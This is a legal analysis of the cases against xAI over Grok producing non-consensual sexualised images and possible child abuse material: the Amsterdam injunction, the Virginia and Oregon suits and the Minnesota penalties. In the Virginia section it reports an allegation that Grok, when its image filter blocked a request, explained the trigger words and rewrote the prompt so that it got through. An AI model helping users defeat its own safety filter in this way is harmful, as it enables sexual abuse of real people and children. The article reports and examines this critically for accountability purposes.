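Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February 2026 it demanded that xAI and X stop generating and distributing CSAM, and undressed pictures of real people without their consent. It received no answer and served a summons on 24 February, choosing summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can quickly impose an order without a full trial. The Amsterdam District Court gave judgment on 26 March (Rechtbank Amsterdam, *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026*, 2026).

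On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of image. They said xAI had strengthened its protections for children around 4 January and had imposed worldwide restrictions on pictures of real people in revealing clothes by 20 January. The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said its tests still produced such material. The lawyers asked for the accounts, prompts and dates so their clients could investigate. That same day Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether the person had agreed.

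The judge emphasised the timing, writing that the companies issued their denial on the day Offlimits made the video. According to the judgment's own chronology, they had issued it three days earlier, and on 9 March the lawyers wrote only that they could not verify what Offlimits had told them. The error hardly affects the reasoning, since the companies maintained their position in the proceedings.

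The judge found other problems with that position. The companies argued that Grok could no longer generate CSAM, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The safeguards they described covered Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not the separate app. The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok on X had refused them, but the judge still had doubts.

The evidence on CSAM was weaker. Offlimits had produced a sexualised picture of an invented girl who it said was about 14. The judge thought her age uncertain and did not decide whether the picture was illegal. But the companies admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning ages under 18, because such testing was prohibited. Their caution was legitimate, but the judge had good reason to ask how they could then be so certain. xAI could at least have tested its filters with the image generator switched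 off.

The companies also argued that users make the images, using Grok only as a tool. The judge held that xAI could still be subject to an order, because it controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. The judge did not need to decide whether xAI was also liable for the images and left that question open, so the ruling does not establish that developers are responsible for everything their users make. For a release decision, though, control may matter more than liability, because only the developer can change the product for everyone.

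For real people, the Amsterdam judge relied on the GDPR, because a video showing someone's face uses that person's data and nobody had asked for consent. Under this approach, it does not matter whether viewers believe the picture. That avoids the company's defence in Britain, where the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), the company argues there that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy.

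The judge prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from making or distributing CSAM there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI violates the undressing ban, and X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, must also withdraw Grok if xAI violates the CSAM ban. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. If all three disobeyed for 100 days, they would owe €30 million in total, and the penalty would put no further pressure on them unless a court set a new one.

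The order on undressing depends on where the victim lives, whereas X's January restriction depended on local law and presumably on where the user was. A photograph doesn't reveal where its subject lives, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI can obey only by withdrawing the function everywhere. The judge did not write this, but the company seems to have no other way to be sure of complying.

The companies have apparently not announced an appeal. An appeal would not automatically have suspended the order, because the judge made it enforceable at once. In these summary proceedings, the judge had to decide only whether there was enough doubt about the safeguards to justify an order. A full trial could examine how often the safeguards failed.

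### What Virginia and Oregon allege

American authorities first acted against Grok's images in January 2026, when California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*). Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance, seeking penalties and an injunction (City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026)). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

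Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia points to written promises of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and says these misled people who used Grok or had accounts on X. A court might also consider Musk's statement on 14 January that Grok should allow nudity only of imaginary adults and "not real ones". The states need to show that such assurances were false or misleading when the company gave them.

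FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) describes several allegations about how the company behaved after the release:

- When X limited image editing to subscribers in January, its revenue from purchases in the mobile app rose by 18% in a single day.
- xAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 135,000 reports of suspected exploitation between September and December 2025. Police could not initially use over 90% of them, because xAI had left out basic information about users and their locations.
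- Shortly before Virginia sued, its investigators found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent. When Grok blocked a request, it explained which words had caused the block and wrote a new version that succeeded.

The last allegation, if true, is the most damaging to the company's defence. In its post of 23 November, X's safety team said that people who made this material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", but users would not have had to work hard if the chatbot itself offered them a way round its filter. A developer could find this fault before release by checking what the chat model writes after the image filter refuses a request. The same investigators' results raise doubts about compliance in Amsterdam, since Grok would presumably treat a photograph of a Dutch woman in the same way.

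Oregon's lawsuit goes further than Virginia's. It alleges that the companies failed to disclose significant defects they knew about, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). A company could answer Virginia's case by showing that it had described its safeguards accurately, but that would not be enough in Oregon, which is also challenging the decision to release the product with those safeguards.

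According to Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*, SpaceX Super Intelligence blames users who evaded its safeguards, and says it automatically screens every prompt and finished image and keeps testing and adjusting its protections as users change tactics. Before the suit, its representatives met Virginia officials but declined to sign an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, a formal settlement used in consumer cases. Declining to sign is not an admission, because a company that believes it has obeyed the law has little reason to accept such terms.

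More than a dozen private suits are also under way. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* describes one in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI abandoned safeguards that were standard in the industry. A federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to move a proposed class action to Texas or put it on hold. xAI has also sought to hold a user responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man in Texas, alleging that he used Grok to make CSAM in breach of its terms of service. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this was thought to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. The two kinds of case are compatible, because a user may have broken the law with a tool that its developer should have made safer.

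### Minnesota and the cost of each failure

In July 2026 xAI also sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, to block a state law with far larger penalties. The sums at stake depend on what a court counts as one violation:

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam order | €100,000, up to €10 million per company | Each day of disobedience |
| Virginia's suit | $2,500 | Each wilful violation |
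| Oregon's suit | $25,000 | Each wilful violation |
| Minnesota's law | $500,000 | Each unlawful access, download or use |

The maximum total penalty in Virginia depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each misleading statement, twenty statements would carry a maximum of $50,000, at $2,500 per wilful violation. But Virginia also notes that about 6.4 million X accounts appear to belong to people in the state. If the court treated each account holder as the victim of a separate wilful violation, the maximum would be $16 billion, though no court is likely to impose anything near that. Oregon has asked its court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately.

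Minnesota's penalty applies to each use, so it could grow with every picture. If people in the state made 10,000 attempts to undress someone in a picture and the filters stopped 99.5% of them, the remaining 50 could cost the company $25 million. If the law makes no allowance for good safeguards, xAI can reasonably complain that it punishes a careful developer for failures that nobody knows how to eliminate. But if the fine per picture were small, a company might treat it as a cost of doing business.

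### When no filter is perfect

The companies told the Amsterdam court that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. They were right, judging by the failure rates that OpenAI publishes for its own filters. If the law required such a guarantee, developers could comply only by refusing to edit any photographs of people, and millions of people could no longer use these tools to remove a stranger from a holiday picture.

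Most of these laws do not require developers to prevent every failure. The EU ban requires reasonable and adequate safeguards, and Virginia's civil penalties apply only to wilful violations. The Amsterdam order comes closest to requiring perfection, since its wording makes no exception for rare failures. But the judge imposed it after the companies had insisted that the images were impossible to make, and remarked that they would owe nothing if this was true. The judge might well have decided that no order was needed if the companies had instead admitted a small failure rate, published their tests and fixed the faults Offlimits reported.

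Competitors' products are the best evidence of what was feasible. In the Reuters test, Grok complied with 67% of requests even in the second round, while its three rivals refused them all. A court can conclude that Grok's failure rate was avoidable without knowing the lowest achievable rate. The comparison would be less helpful if Grok failed on 2% of requests and its rivals on 1%. The court would then need much larger tests, with the same prompts for each product, and someone would have to decide how many harmless requests a developer can reasonably block to make its product safer.

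If companies are judged by their promises, they can protect themselves by promising less. A developer that replaced "zero tolerance" with a vague commitment to safety would be harder to sue for deception, although its product would be no safer. Oregon's claim about the release itself and the EU's ban avoid this problem because both depend on what the system does. They also give a developer a reason to keep records of its pre-launch tests, since it may later have to prove that its safeguards were adequate at release.
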